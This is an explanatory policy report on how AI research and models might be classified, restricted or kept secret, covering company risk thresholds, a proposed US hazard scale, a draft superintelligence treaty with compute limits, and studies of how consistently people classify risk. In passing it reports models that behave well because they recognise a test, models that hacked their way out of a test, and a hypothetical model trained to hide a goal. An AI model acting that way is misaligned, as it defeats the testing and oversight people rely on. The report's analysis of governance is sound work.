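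The declaration may also have changed little. Since February, crossing a threshold hasn't obliged Anthropic to stop, so the main consequences are more reporting and closer scrutiny.

The companies would classify a doubling in the pace of progress differently. It would meet Anthropic's threshold and arguably Google DeepMind's, which is "substantially" faster progress. It would fall far short of OpenAI's Critical grade, which requires roughly a fivefold speed-up over several months and is the only OpenAI grade that requires safeguards during development. Even a fourfold speed-up would not reach that grade. In November, OpenAI published its own evidence of acceleration, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) as similar to METR's but less alarming.

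### How outsiders rate the frameworks

In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a good deal without new ideas.

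Nearly all the companies failed to quantify how much risk they would accept or to say which abilities would make them pause development. These scores measure the companies' written commitments, and a company might behave better or worse than it promised. Some of the documents have since changed, and dropping a commitment to pause would, if anything, lower Anthropic's score.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, including companies' conduct and transparency. A panel of independent experts gives each company letter grades based on 35 indicators. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or D minus. The institute campaigns for strict regulation of AI, which may affect what it measures, but Stelling and colleagues also found low marks across the industry using a different method.

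*Risk Tiers* (2025), by a group led by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, says a tier should depend on expected harm rather than on ability alone. It recommends that developers estimate that harm with risk models, which trace each step from a model's ability to an injury or loss. It also recommends that they decide on the safeguards for each tier before a model reaches it.

Stating risk as expected harm gives testers a target, which a label like "High" does not. Suppose a model without safeguards would add 200 expected deaths a year, and the highest acceptable figure is 10. The safeguards then have to prevent at least 95% of those deaths, and testers can try to find out whether they do. A label also stays the same whether ten employees or ten million customers can use the model, although the expected harm could be very different.

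The company frameworks come closest to meeting the third requirement, since most attach safeguards to thresholds. But Anthropic's experience suggests that advance commitments tend to weaken as they become more burdensome. There has been little progress on the first two requirements, partly because the estimates are so uncertain. The 200 deaths in the example could easily be 20 or 2,000, and a company would have a strong incentive to choose 20. Expected harm is a better basis for a tier only if someone independent checks the estimate.

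### A public hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned US proposal from November, would have the government set the levels instead. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define AI hazard levels and the safeguards required at each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

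The proposal is modeled on biosafety levels and the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities. A nuclear facility's category depends mainly on how much radioactive material it holds. Analysts compare the quantity of each material with a published threshold and consider what a release could do if the safeguards failed. The highest category is for facilities that could seriously harm people beyond the site, and the lowest is for those whose effects would stay local. An operator's promises about safety do not affect the category.

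Under the proposal, federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check safeguards "as models are built". They would have no say over business decisions or what a chatbot may discuss. For military AI, the proposal adds independent testing before deployment and possible liability for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks.

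A public scale would make models comparable and stop companies from moving their own thresholds. It would also ease competitive pressure, because no developer would lose its lead by being the only one to obey. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, reports that in June Anthropic called for a similar measure, government authority over risky models.

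The main objection is that AI hazards are much harder to measure than plutonium, which an inspector can weigh. In comments on an earlier plan for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that there are not yet any metrics for loss of control and self-improvement, or a body of certified assessors. It warned that the plan reduced several years of work to single sentences. The same criticism seems to apply to a six-month deadline for hazard levels.

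Supporters can reply that companies already grade their models with the same poor measurements, but in private and with money at stake, so leaving the job to them doesn't improve the metrics. Broad levels can also work with imprecise measurements. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to settle whether Anthropic has passed a threshold of exactly two, but narrow enough to show that the company isn't near five. And when a model's level is uncertain, a public scale can default to the higher one, which a company under commercial pressure will often be reluctant to do.

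This reply is fairly convincing for weapons and cyberattacks, for which developers already have many tests. It's weaker for loss of control, where a model may behave well because it recognises the test. The agencies would probably do better to publish levels for weapons and cyberattacks within the six months, and to base provisional rules for loss of control on things they can check, such as whether a model can access the internet or its own training code.

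The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill before Congress, takes a rival approach. It would let each very large developer keep its own framework but require it to hire a licensed outside verifier (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026). The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Hashim and colleagues report that the version released in November adds a category of catastrophic risk from self-improvement. This approach adapts quickly because nobody has to amend a national scale when a new danger appears. But two verifiers could accept very different levels of risk, and a developer could choose the more lenient one.

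The Trump administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration has not released the text, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it is unclear which models the framework covers. An unpublished framework can still influence the companies that have seen it, but researchers elsewhere can't use it to classify their own work.

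Other governments are considering the same problem. In China, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national standards committee TC260, includes an appendix on grading AI risks and warns in its preface that AI is beginning to improve itself. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's approach to AI, including a lack of agreed definitions of acceptable risk and a lack of controls on internal deployment and training.

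The examiners in the US proposal may matter more for research than the levels, which would still cover only models. An examiner with full access would be on site during training. When the first warning signs appeared at OpenAI in May 2026, an outside examiner whose only job was safety might have insisted on an explanation before the hacking tests resumed.

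## Prohibited, controlled and secret research

Safety levels and federal examiners change how a company does its research but usually don't stop it. Under a few stricter schemes, the risk class determines whether people may do the research at all, or publish it afterwards. The United States has treated knowledge about nuclear weapons this way since 1946. For AI, such schemes are still only proposals.

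### The research classes in a draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the advance of general AI, possibly for decades. They believe superintelligence would plausibly lead to human extinction, and that even a 10% chance of this would justify the treaty. They accept that the political will doesn't exist yet.

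Article VIII classifies research instead of models. It restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to enforce, and names four kinds:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or greatly reduce the computing power it needs
- ways of training a model across many scattered sites, or of getting round the treaty's limits on computation
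- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A technical body would then divide restricted research into two classes.

| Class | What belongs in it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, that doesn't advance general abilities | Countries permit and encourage it |
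| Controlled | Restricted research that the technical body allows | The country monitors it and opens it to the body for review |
| Prohibited | Restricted research that the technical body forbids | Nobody may do it, fund it, host it, supervise it, teach it or publish it |

The draft leaves it to a research division, with a representative from each member country, to decide which restricted research would be controlled and which prohibited. The division would also answer researchers who were unsure about their own work, and could propose new boundaries as the field changed. In urgent cases the head of the technical body could move a boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto.

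Many cases would be hard to classify. Suppose a team working on medical scans finds a way to train its model with a tenth of the usual computing power. The medical application is unrestricted, but Article VIII restricts the method if it also works for general-purpose models. The team couldn't have known this before running the experiment. Under the draft, each country would set up a secure system for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries. However, a team that reports its discovery may never be able to publish it, so it has an incentive to describe the method as useful only for scans.

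The classes also do not account for misuse. A program that designs toxins is a particular application, so Article VIII would probably leave it unrestricted, even though the Biosecurity Data Levels might restrict data used to build a similar program for viruses. That is reasonable for a treaty about superintelligence, but any country that signed it would need a separate scheme for misuse.

### How the coalition would check compliance

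Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explained the categories to them and punished violations. The United States and China would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum abroad. If the council agreed that a site looked suspicious, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

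Whether this could work depends on how many people the inspectors would have to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Interviewing 5,000 people is clearly possible, and a determined coalition might manage 70,000. But Scher and colleagues concede that a project on a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. The checks would therefore work less well against a small group with an original idea than against large projects that use today's methods.

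The treaty also rests on Scher and colleagues' judgement in August 2025 that existing models didn't seem capable enough to advance superintelligence substantially through their own work. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast, mostly because of help from AI, suggests that some now are. If so, people could do restricted research by running a permitted model on monitored chips. Scher and colleagues recognised that AI able to automate much of its own development would require controls on the use of models as well as on training, and that controls on use would be more invasive.

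### Limits on training computation

Article IV limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The country reports the code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve in writing; the developer may use only techniques on an approved list |
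| More than 10²⁴ | A ban, with possible exceptions for things like safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology |

The main ban starts at a tenth of the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, used about three times the main ban's limit. A separate limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of existing models.

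The approved list connects these limits to the research classes. If inspectors found an unfamiliar technique in a training run, it would be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would put every large group of AI chips under monitoring. Owners could keep up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or the equivalent, without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. The time such a group needs to reach a limit is:

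time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

Scher and colleagues assume low-precision arithmetic and chips that achieve half of their theoretical speed, which comes to about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip. Sixteen unmonitored chips, doing just under 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, would therefore reach the lower limit of 10²² operations in about 7.3 days and the upper limit of 10²⁴ in about two years. If people learned to train one model across ten such groups in different places, the two years would shrink to about ten weeks, which is why Article VIII restricts research on this kind of training.

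### Why the limits need research controls

Limits on computation restrain abilities only while the same computation buys the same abilities. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year:

operations needed after *t* years = operations needed today ÷ 3ᵗ

At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²³ in two years and 10²² in a little over four. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then train it in about a week. The coalition could lower its limits every year to keep up, but the 16-chip allowance would fall to fewer than two chips after two years, and eventually the coalition would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

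They also worry that a sudden jump in efficiency could make the limits ineffective before anybody had time to lower them. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A completely different approach to AI might need very little computation from the start.

The argument from average progress is convincing, and it doesn't require a perfect ban on research. If controls only slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the hundredfold fall would take more than 11 years instead of about four. Controls would be less effective against a sudden jump, since a single successful project could be enough to cause one. Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea".

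### Secrecy under the Atomic Energy Act

The main precedent for controlling knowledge itself is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. This information was secret unless a government commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. An official normally has to decide to make a document secret, but Restricted Data is "born secret", even if a private citizen or a university physicist works it out without government help.

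Congress loosened the rules in 1954 to promote civilian nuclear power. The revised Act let industry access some Restricted Data and let the commission release information if this posed no "undue risk". It also made it official policy to encourage the free exchange of ideas and criticism. Born secrets therefore need not stay secret, and the US government has since released many of them.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Act as a ready precedent for classifying AI research. The comparison has weaknesses, some of which they point out. Much of the physics behind the bomb was public long before 1946, and a bomb still requires materials that the public can't get, so it is hard to tell how much secrecy slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. AI developers need far less specialised equipment, so limiting the spread of AI would depend more on secrecy.

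AI research is also harder to define. Officials can usually recognise a bomb design from its subject, but a dangerous advance in AI might look like a slightly better way of adjusting a model during training. A born-secret rule broad enough to cover such an advance would probably also cover thousands of harmless papers.

### Whether American courts would allow it

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher conclude that it would be the main obstacle to secret AI research. Their argument has four premises:

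1. AI research is speech that the First Amendment protects.
2. A scheme that forbids researchers to publish is a "classic prior restraint", meaning that the government suppresses speech before anyone hears it.
3. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional, and allow one only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.
4. Nobody has yet produced hard evidence that publishing AI research would cause harm of this kind.

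Courts would therefore probably strike down a broad secrecy scheme, but they might uphold an order against a particular paper if the evidence were good enough.

The premise about speech is strong for universities, since courts have long protected academic freedom. Company research is probably protected too, but perhaps less. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, and the courts that heard the case treated its source code as expression. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning would protect training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss. It probably wouldn't protect a model's weights, because those are instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court has never settled the matter, though.

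The premise about prior restraint concerns enforcement, because labeling a paper secret doesn't stop anyone from printing it. In 1971 the New York Times obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the government had to ask the courts to stop publication, and lost. The test of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm comes from one of the opinions in that case.

In 1979, the US government persuaded a district court to block an article in The Progressive magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. The court reasoned that a nuclear war would end everyone's freedom of speech. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the law can treat nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone produces it. The case is therefore weak support for keeping AI research secret,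 even though the government could point to cities that nuclear bombs had already destroyed.

The premise about evidence is the most likely to change. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not been shown to cause destruction. The incidents of 2026 caused limited damage, and nobody has traced them to a published paper. It would still be hard to show that a better training method causes "direct" harm, as the test requires, because somebody else would have to use it to build a dangerous model. A tested recipe for a pathogen would come much closer to meeting the test.

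Mark and Scher think research classification is a sound policy, and Scher helped write the draft treaty, so their doubts about whether the policy is legal are more credible than the same doubts from an opponent. Signing the treaty wouldn't resolve those doubts, because a treaty can't override the Constitution.

They think requiring a licence to release a model would be easier to defend. Courts accept licensing of speech if the standards are clear, decisions are quick, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. This gives American lawmakers a reason to keep classifying models, even where the research behind them is the greater worry.

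Congress would have to pass a law before any agency could classify AI research, since none now has that power. An ordinary agency would be slow to update its categories, because a significant new rule can spend up to 90 days in government review, another 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and up to 90 more in a final review. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this procedure. The exemption would let the agency act faster but would remove some of the usual opportunities to object to a bad category.

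### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in the United States. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that their announcement cited the Hugging Face break-in. The bill classifies systems, but it would also determine which research is legal, because it would make some systems illegal to develop or possess.

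The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that could easily be modified to match human abilities would also count. This threshold is much lower than the draft treaty's, which requires AI to be substantially better than people at everything. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that some employees of AI companies support the bill but that it has little chance of passing in the present Congress.

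The more contentious part of the bill is a list of six "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. A system with any one of them would be illegal. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get round restrictions to hack into computers. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill would ban existing AI, because its sponsors have said today's models can do both.

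This criticism seems right. Whether AI "greatly" accelerates research is debatable, because agents do much of the engineering but have done badly on whole projects, and doubling the pace may not qualify. But one trait is enough for the ban to apply, and OpenAI's models hacked their way out of a test in July. Supporters might reply that they want to pause advanced AI anyway, which is a coherent position, but a pause that ends when there are safety rules is very different from a criminal ban on possessing models people already use. The ban could also easily stop safety research unless the law made an exception, because a team that studies how well models hack needs a model that can hack.

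Another problem is that developers often discover a model's abilities by testing it, so they might not learn that a model is illegal until they have built it. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which would make it risky to train any model that might turn out to have a listed trait. Scher and colleagues would also have preferred to limit abilities directly, but chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. Computation is a crude measure of danger, but developers can calculate it before they start training.

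Casar has since suggested a narrower bill on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Its drafters would need to define the term, which appears once, undefined, in the current bill.

### Withholding results voluntarily

Researchers sometimes keep dangerous results secret even when no law requires it. Before the United States joined the Second World War, physicists feared that Nazi Germany would use their work to build an atomic bomb. Led by Leo Szilard, they began withholding papers from publication in 1940. The most important was probably a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but got them wrong, and turned instead to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. A history that Mark and Scher quote suggests that the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists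 had seen the American result.

It helped the physicists that they were few, that they agreed on the danger, and that a single measurement happened to matter a great deal. They were also lucky that the German measurement was wrong, because a correct one would have made their silence pointless.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect newer American standards, which both companies now plan to adopt in the first half of 2027.

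Withholding makes good sense here because a defence already exists and people need time to install it. But two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third developer may well find them too, and might not announce it. The secrecy will probably protect people for only months or a few years.

Compulsory secrecy would bind that third developer, at least if it were in the same country. Voluntary withholding works only as long as everybody who knows the result agrees to keep it secret, but it can begin the same day, and no one has to define the dangerous category in advance or satisfy a court. The government might well have failed the legal test in this case, because the companies themselves say the threat is not immediate.

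The motives for secrecy also differ. Szilard and his colleagues gave up credit for their discoveries, but an AI company that keeps a training method secret can benefit by keeping it from competitors. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a company is being careful or just protecting its business. It would help if companies had to show withheld results to an independent reviewer, who could at least check whether they were dangerous.

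### The case for openness

Published research gets checked by people who have no stake in its being right. The German mistake about graphite survived partly because the scientists who could have corrected it kept quiet. That was fortunate in wartime, but a similar mistake in a secret test for deceptive AI could lead a developer to trust a dangerous model. Many safety methods are new and poorly understood, so they need outside criticism more than most research does.

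People also need to know about dangers to protect themselves. A hospital can't replace its weak encryption algorithms first if it doesn't know which ones are weak. More generally, secrecy would keep knowledge of how AI models fail from most of the academics who might find a remedy, while the companies that built the models kept using that knowledge.

Governments have been badly wrong about which research to restrict. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon until 1996, and Bernstein complained that the licensing rules kept him from teaching his own method or presenting it at conferences. Encryption now protects ordinary banking and shopping. Officials in the 1990s had reason to think it would also help criminals and enemies, but they greatly underestimated how much everybody else would gain. Officials who classify AI research would have to make a similar guess about a technology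 with many more uses.

Secrecy also concentrates power. Under the draft treaty, two governments would have the final say over which ideas people everywhere could study, teach and publish. Scher and colleagues admit that tracking researchers and chips could help an authoritarian government. They reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This reply is serious, but it assumes that somebody is likely to build superintelligence and keep control of it. People who doubt that will see the treaty as giving up freedom to guard against a danger that may never arise.

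Finally, secrets get out. The Progressive case ended when someone else published similar information, and leaking a training method that fits on a page is much easier than building a bomb. When a secret leaks to a few determined people, they can misuse it while everyone else still lacks the knowledge to respond.

The main argument against openness is that nobody can undo publication. If a paper lets many people cause a catastrophe and no defence exists, later criticism of the paper won't help. This is a good reason to withhold a few specific results, but it doesn't justify secrecy for whole fields. Whether to restrict research on general training methods depends mostly on how likely superintelligence is to cause extinction and how much a halt would reduce that chance. Somebody who accepts the 10% figure and thinks the treaty would work could accept the whole case for openness and still sign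 the treaty.

For most other research, it seems best to publish by default and withhold a result only when there is a specific danger, with a date for reviewing the decision. The cryptographic methods would be a good place to start, because publishing them would do much less harm once the old algorithms were out of use. Even then, anyone who had stored old encrypted messages might be able to decrypt them.

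## How consistently research is classified

A rule that forbids or delays research is hard to defend if the outcome depends on who reads the proposal. A good scheme is consistent, meaning that different people using it choose the same class, and accurate, meaning that the class is right. Consistency is much easier to measure, because for most research nobody knows the right class. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since reviewers can all make the same mistake.

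### The Georgetown experiment

The best-known test of consistency is a survey experiment by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) compared four frameworks that the centre had developed with the US Department of Homeland Security and the OECD. All four classify finished AI systems rather than research.

The 361 participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They lived in the United States and had at least finished high school, but only 13% said they were highly familiar with AI. In two rounds in late 2020, each participant read short descriptions of three to five systems, such as a missile defence system, a credit scorer and a program that finds icebergs in satellite images. They then chose a level for each characteristic in the framework they had been given, producing 1,831 classifications.

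Aiken counted a characteristic of a system as consistently classified if at least 65% of participants chose the same level for it, and as accurately classified if that level also matched a consensus among experts, usually three to five.

| Framework | Characteristics | Levels of autonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Autonomy and impact | High, medium, low, none | Without a written rubric, the average participant matched the experts 43% of the time |
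| B | Autonomy and impact | Significant, some, minimal | Individual accuracy close to C's, but less agreement |
| C | Autonomy and impact | Action, decision, perception | 44% of characteristics consistent and accurate; the average participant matched the experts 60% of the time |
| D | Nine, including autonomy and impact | High, medium, low, none | 51% consistent, 48% accurate |

Framework D's lead comes from its seven extra characteristics, some of which are easy to classify, such as the industry that uses the system. On autonomy and impact alone, C and D were almost equally consistent, at 44% and 43%.

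The rubric was a grid that summarised what each combination of autonomy and impact meant. In the first round, Aiken showed it to only some of the people using Framework A, and their answers were significantly more consistent and accurate than the others'. Everyone in the second round had a rubric, so the experiment doesn't show how much rubrics helped with the other frameworks. Even with a rubric, participants failed to agree on more than half of the characteristics in Framework C.

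Participants had the most trouble rating autonomy. With Framework C, they matched the experts on 73% of impact ratings but only 48% of autonomy ratings. Guessing among the three levels would match about 33%. With Framework D, they agreed on the autonomy of only one of the seven systems, a program that predicts drug interactions, and 76% of those who rated it chose medium autonomy, while the experts chose low.

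Aiken suggests that participants lacked technical knowledge and that public descriptions of AI systems rarely contain enough detail. Another likely reason is that people disagree about what counts as acting. The iceberg program automatically adds what it finds to a safety database, which officials then consult. One person could reasonably call this an action, while another could say the program only informs the officials. Labels that say what a system does, like "action" and "decision", worked somewhat better than "high" and "medium".

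Impact is easier to imagine, but people can misjudge it. 64% of participants thought a tool that scores the quality of face photographs posed a fundamental risk to human rights, perhaps because they had read about facial recognition.

Experience may not help much, though the evidence comes from only eleven people. The US government employees who took the survey matched the experts 58% of the time, against 52% for the Mechanical Turk participants, and they too were more consistent on impact than on autonomy. This is worrying for schemes that grade loss of control by autonomy, especially because a research proposal describes a system that nobody has built yet.

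### Later tests on AI systems

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment exactly. The closest attempt is in the OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022), which expanded Framework D. In an open survey, 151 people from government, business, universities and civil society each classified one of seven systems. Average consistency was 85% on whether data could identify a person, 70% on risks to human rights and 52% on the quality of the data. The OECD assumed that the criteria people answered inconsistently required in-depth knowledge of the system, and marked them for use only where "objective and consistent information is available".

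In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) asked 16 professionals in AI-related fields to sort eight systems into the risk classes of the draft EU AI Act. Four were obvious cases from the Act, and four were cases that other researchers had found difficult. Each participant classified half of the systems unaided and the other half with a decision tree, a series of questions leading to a class.

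The measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By convention, researchers want at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones.

| | Unaided | With the decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, obvious cases | 66% | 72% |
| Agreement, obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Agreement, difficult cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |

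The gain in correct answers is tiny, from 21 to 23 out of 32. The fall in agreement on difficult cases is more interesting, though the sample is just as small. One such case was a system that detects when a truck driver is tired and plays a sound to keep them driving. Some participants thought it violated human dignity and chose the prohibited class, while others saw it as a workplace tool and chose high risk. When a decision tree includes a question about "significant harm to fundamental rights", people have to answer the question they disagree on.

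People with a similar professional background may agree more, but *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) warns that such agreement measures consistency, not whether their interpretation is valid. In that study, four raters sorted 87 requirements from the Act. They agreed most on duties to keep documents and least on requirements that called for judgement about risks specific to AI.

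In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) watched 11 employees of a large industrial company classify their own AI projects under the final Act, then collected data from 67 more who worked alone. People often struggled to classify a system confidently when it was still under development and its features were undecided, which is the position of nearly all research. Several people also answered the question about prohibited practices incorrectly because they considered how someone might misuse the system instead of its intended use.

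### How reviewers judge research projects

The most relevant evidence on research itself comes from biology. For *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025), Greene, Alexanian and Palmer recruited 18 experienced reviewers of dual-use research and 49 students. Participants assessed up to four real projects from a student competition. For each project, they read a four- to eight-page description, answered questions adapted from US government guidance, rated the risk from 1 to 5, and considered eight precautions, from extra training to stopping the project.

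On two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. The experts disagreed with each other about as much as the students did. Two experts picked at random agreed on 60% of the precautions, only slightly more than the roughly 58% expected if they had recommended precautions at random, at their actual average of 2.4 out of eight.

The guided questions had no measurable effect on the students, who rated each project before and after answering them. A written guide may therefore help people apply a definition, as the Georgetown rubric did, without helping them judge a risk.

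Disagreement between individuals matters less if a committee contains every serious point of view, but a small one often won't. The chance that it has no member who would stop a project is:

chance of no objector = (1 − share of experts who would stop it)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of members

Two of the eight experts who rated a project on spreading protective viruses to crops through insects wanted to stop it. A random committee of five would have a 24% chance of including no one who wanted to stop the project. For a project on making the drug psilocybin in bacteria, which one expert in eight wanted to stop, that chance is 51%. If two universities reviewed the insect project separately, there would be a 36% chance that exactly one of their committees included an objector.

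These figures rest on eight people's opinions, so they are only a rough guide. Greene and colleagues also chose borderline projects on purpose, and real committees can discuss a project and ask the researchers questions. Ordinary projects probably produce much less disagreement, but review matters most for borderline ones.

### Scoring 1,000 preprints by machine

Expert committees can't read everything, so some researchers have tried using language models. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a site where biologists share work before formal review. They narrowed these to 2,361 with a keyword search for dangerous agents, techniques and policy terms, then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to score the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent.

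The model scored each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. It did this three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the researchers averaged the scores. They flagged a paper if it averaged 3 or more on any criterion, where 3 means moderate evidence of concern.

| Group of criteria | Papers scoring 3 or more on at least one |
|---|---|
| Nine outcomes typical of dual-use research of concern | 11.4% |
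| Three signs of work on enhanced pandemic pathogens | 14.2% |
| Five kinds of risky technical detail | 5.3% |
| Any of the 17 | 23.2% |
| All three groups at once | 1.3% |

The most common of the nine dual-use outcomes was a change in which species a pathogen can infect, at 3.5% of papers that the keyword search had selected. If the 1,361 unscored papers were similar, flagged papers would make up about 1% of the whole collection. Sharma and colleagues stress that a flag doesn't mean a paper is dangerous or its authors careless.

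The first of three checks on the scores compared the three runs. Agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, and only eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67. The model was least consistent about routes for making dangerous agents, which are among the details a reviewer would most want to catch.

Second, they scored 500 biology papers that the keyword search had rejected and 500 random papers from a site that mostly covers physics, mathematics and computing. Scores in both groups averaged almost zero. This shows that the model can distinguish work on dangerous pathogens from unrelated work, but not that it can distinguish a dangerous anthrax paper from a harmless one.

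Third, they had another model, gpt-oss-120b, score the selected papers. Its average score was 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the higher average is hard to reconcile with a chart in the same paper that shows most of GPT-4.1's scores at zero. The study has no large comparison with human experts, so nobody knows how many of the 232 flagged papers an expert would worry about, or how many worrying papers the model missed.

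Screening AI papers this way would be harder. The keyword search depended on lists of pathogens and toxins, and AI research has no comparable lists. The abstract of a paper on a dangerous training method might use the same words as thousands of others. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) provides some evidence on how models handle AI papers. Seven language models used one codebook to classify 186 claims about the inner workings of AI. Their agreement was 0.66 on the methods behind the claims and 0.56 on the claims themselves. The task did not involve judging danger, but the models still had trouble agreeing on how to classify the same sentence. Newer models may well do better.

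Even a good screener would raise many false alarms, because dangerous papers are rare. If 100 of 10,000 AI papers were dangerous, a screener that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 585 papers, 495 of them harmless. It would still be useful, since people could read 585 papers instead of 10,000. But it would be a mistake to treat the other 9,415 as cleared, because ten of them would be dangerous.

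### Three invented projects

Schemes can also disagree with each other, even when everybody applies them correctly. Consider three projects:

- A university team trains a small language model to hide a goal, on a computer with no network connection, to test ways of detecting deception.
- Another university team trains a protein model on its own new measurements of how easily natural variants of a coronavirus spread, and plans to put the model online.
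- A company builds an agent on its frontier model to design and run machine-learning experiments for days at a time. It will use the agent only in-house, to find better training methods for its next model.

The table assumes that every scheme applies to all three.

| Scheme, and what it classifies | Deceptive model | Protein model | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's list for expert re-examination (research activities) | Not listed | Not listed, though an ordinary ethics review is likely | **No clear answer:** it is highly autonomous, but a server may not count as a setting with safety risks |
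| Draft superintelligence treaty (research) | Probably unrestricted | Unrestricted | **No clear answer:** it depends on what the agent discovers and on a technical body's decision |
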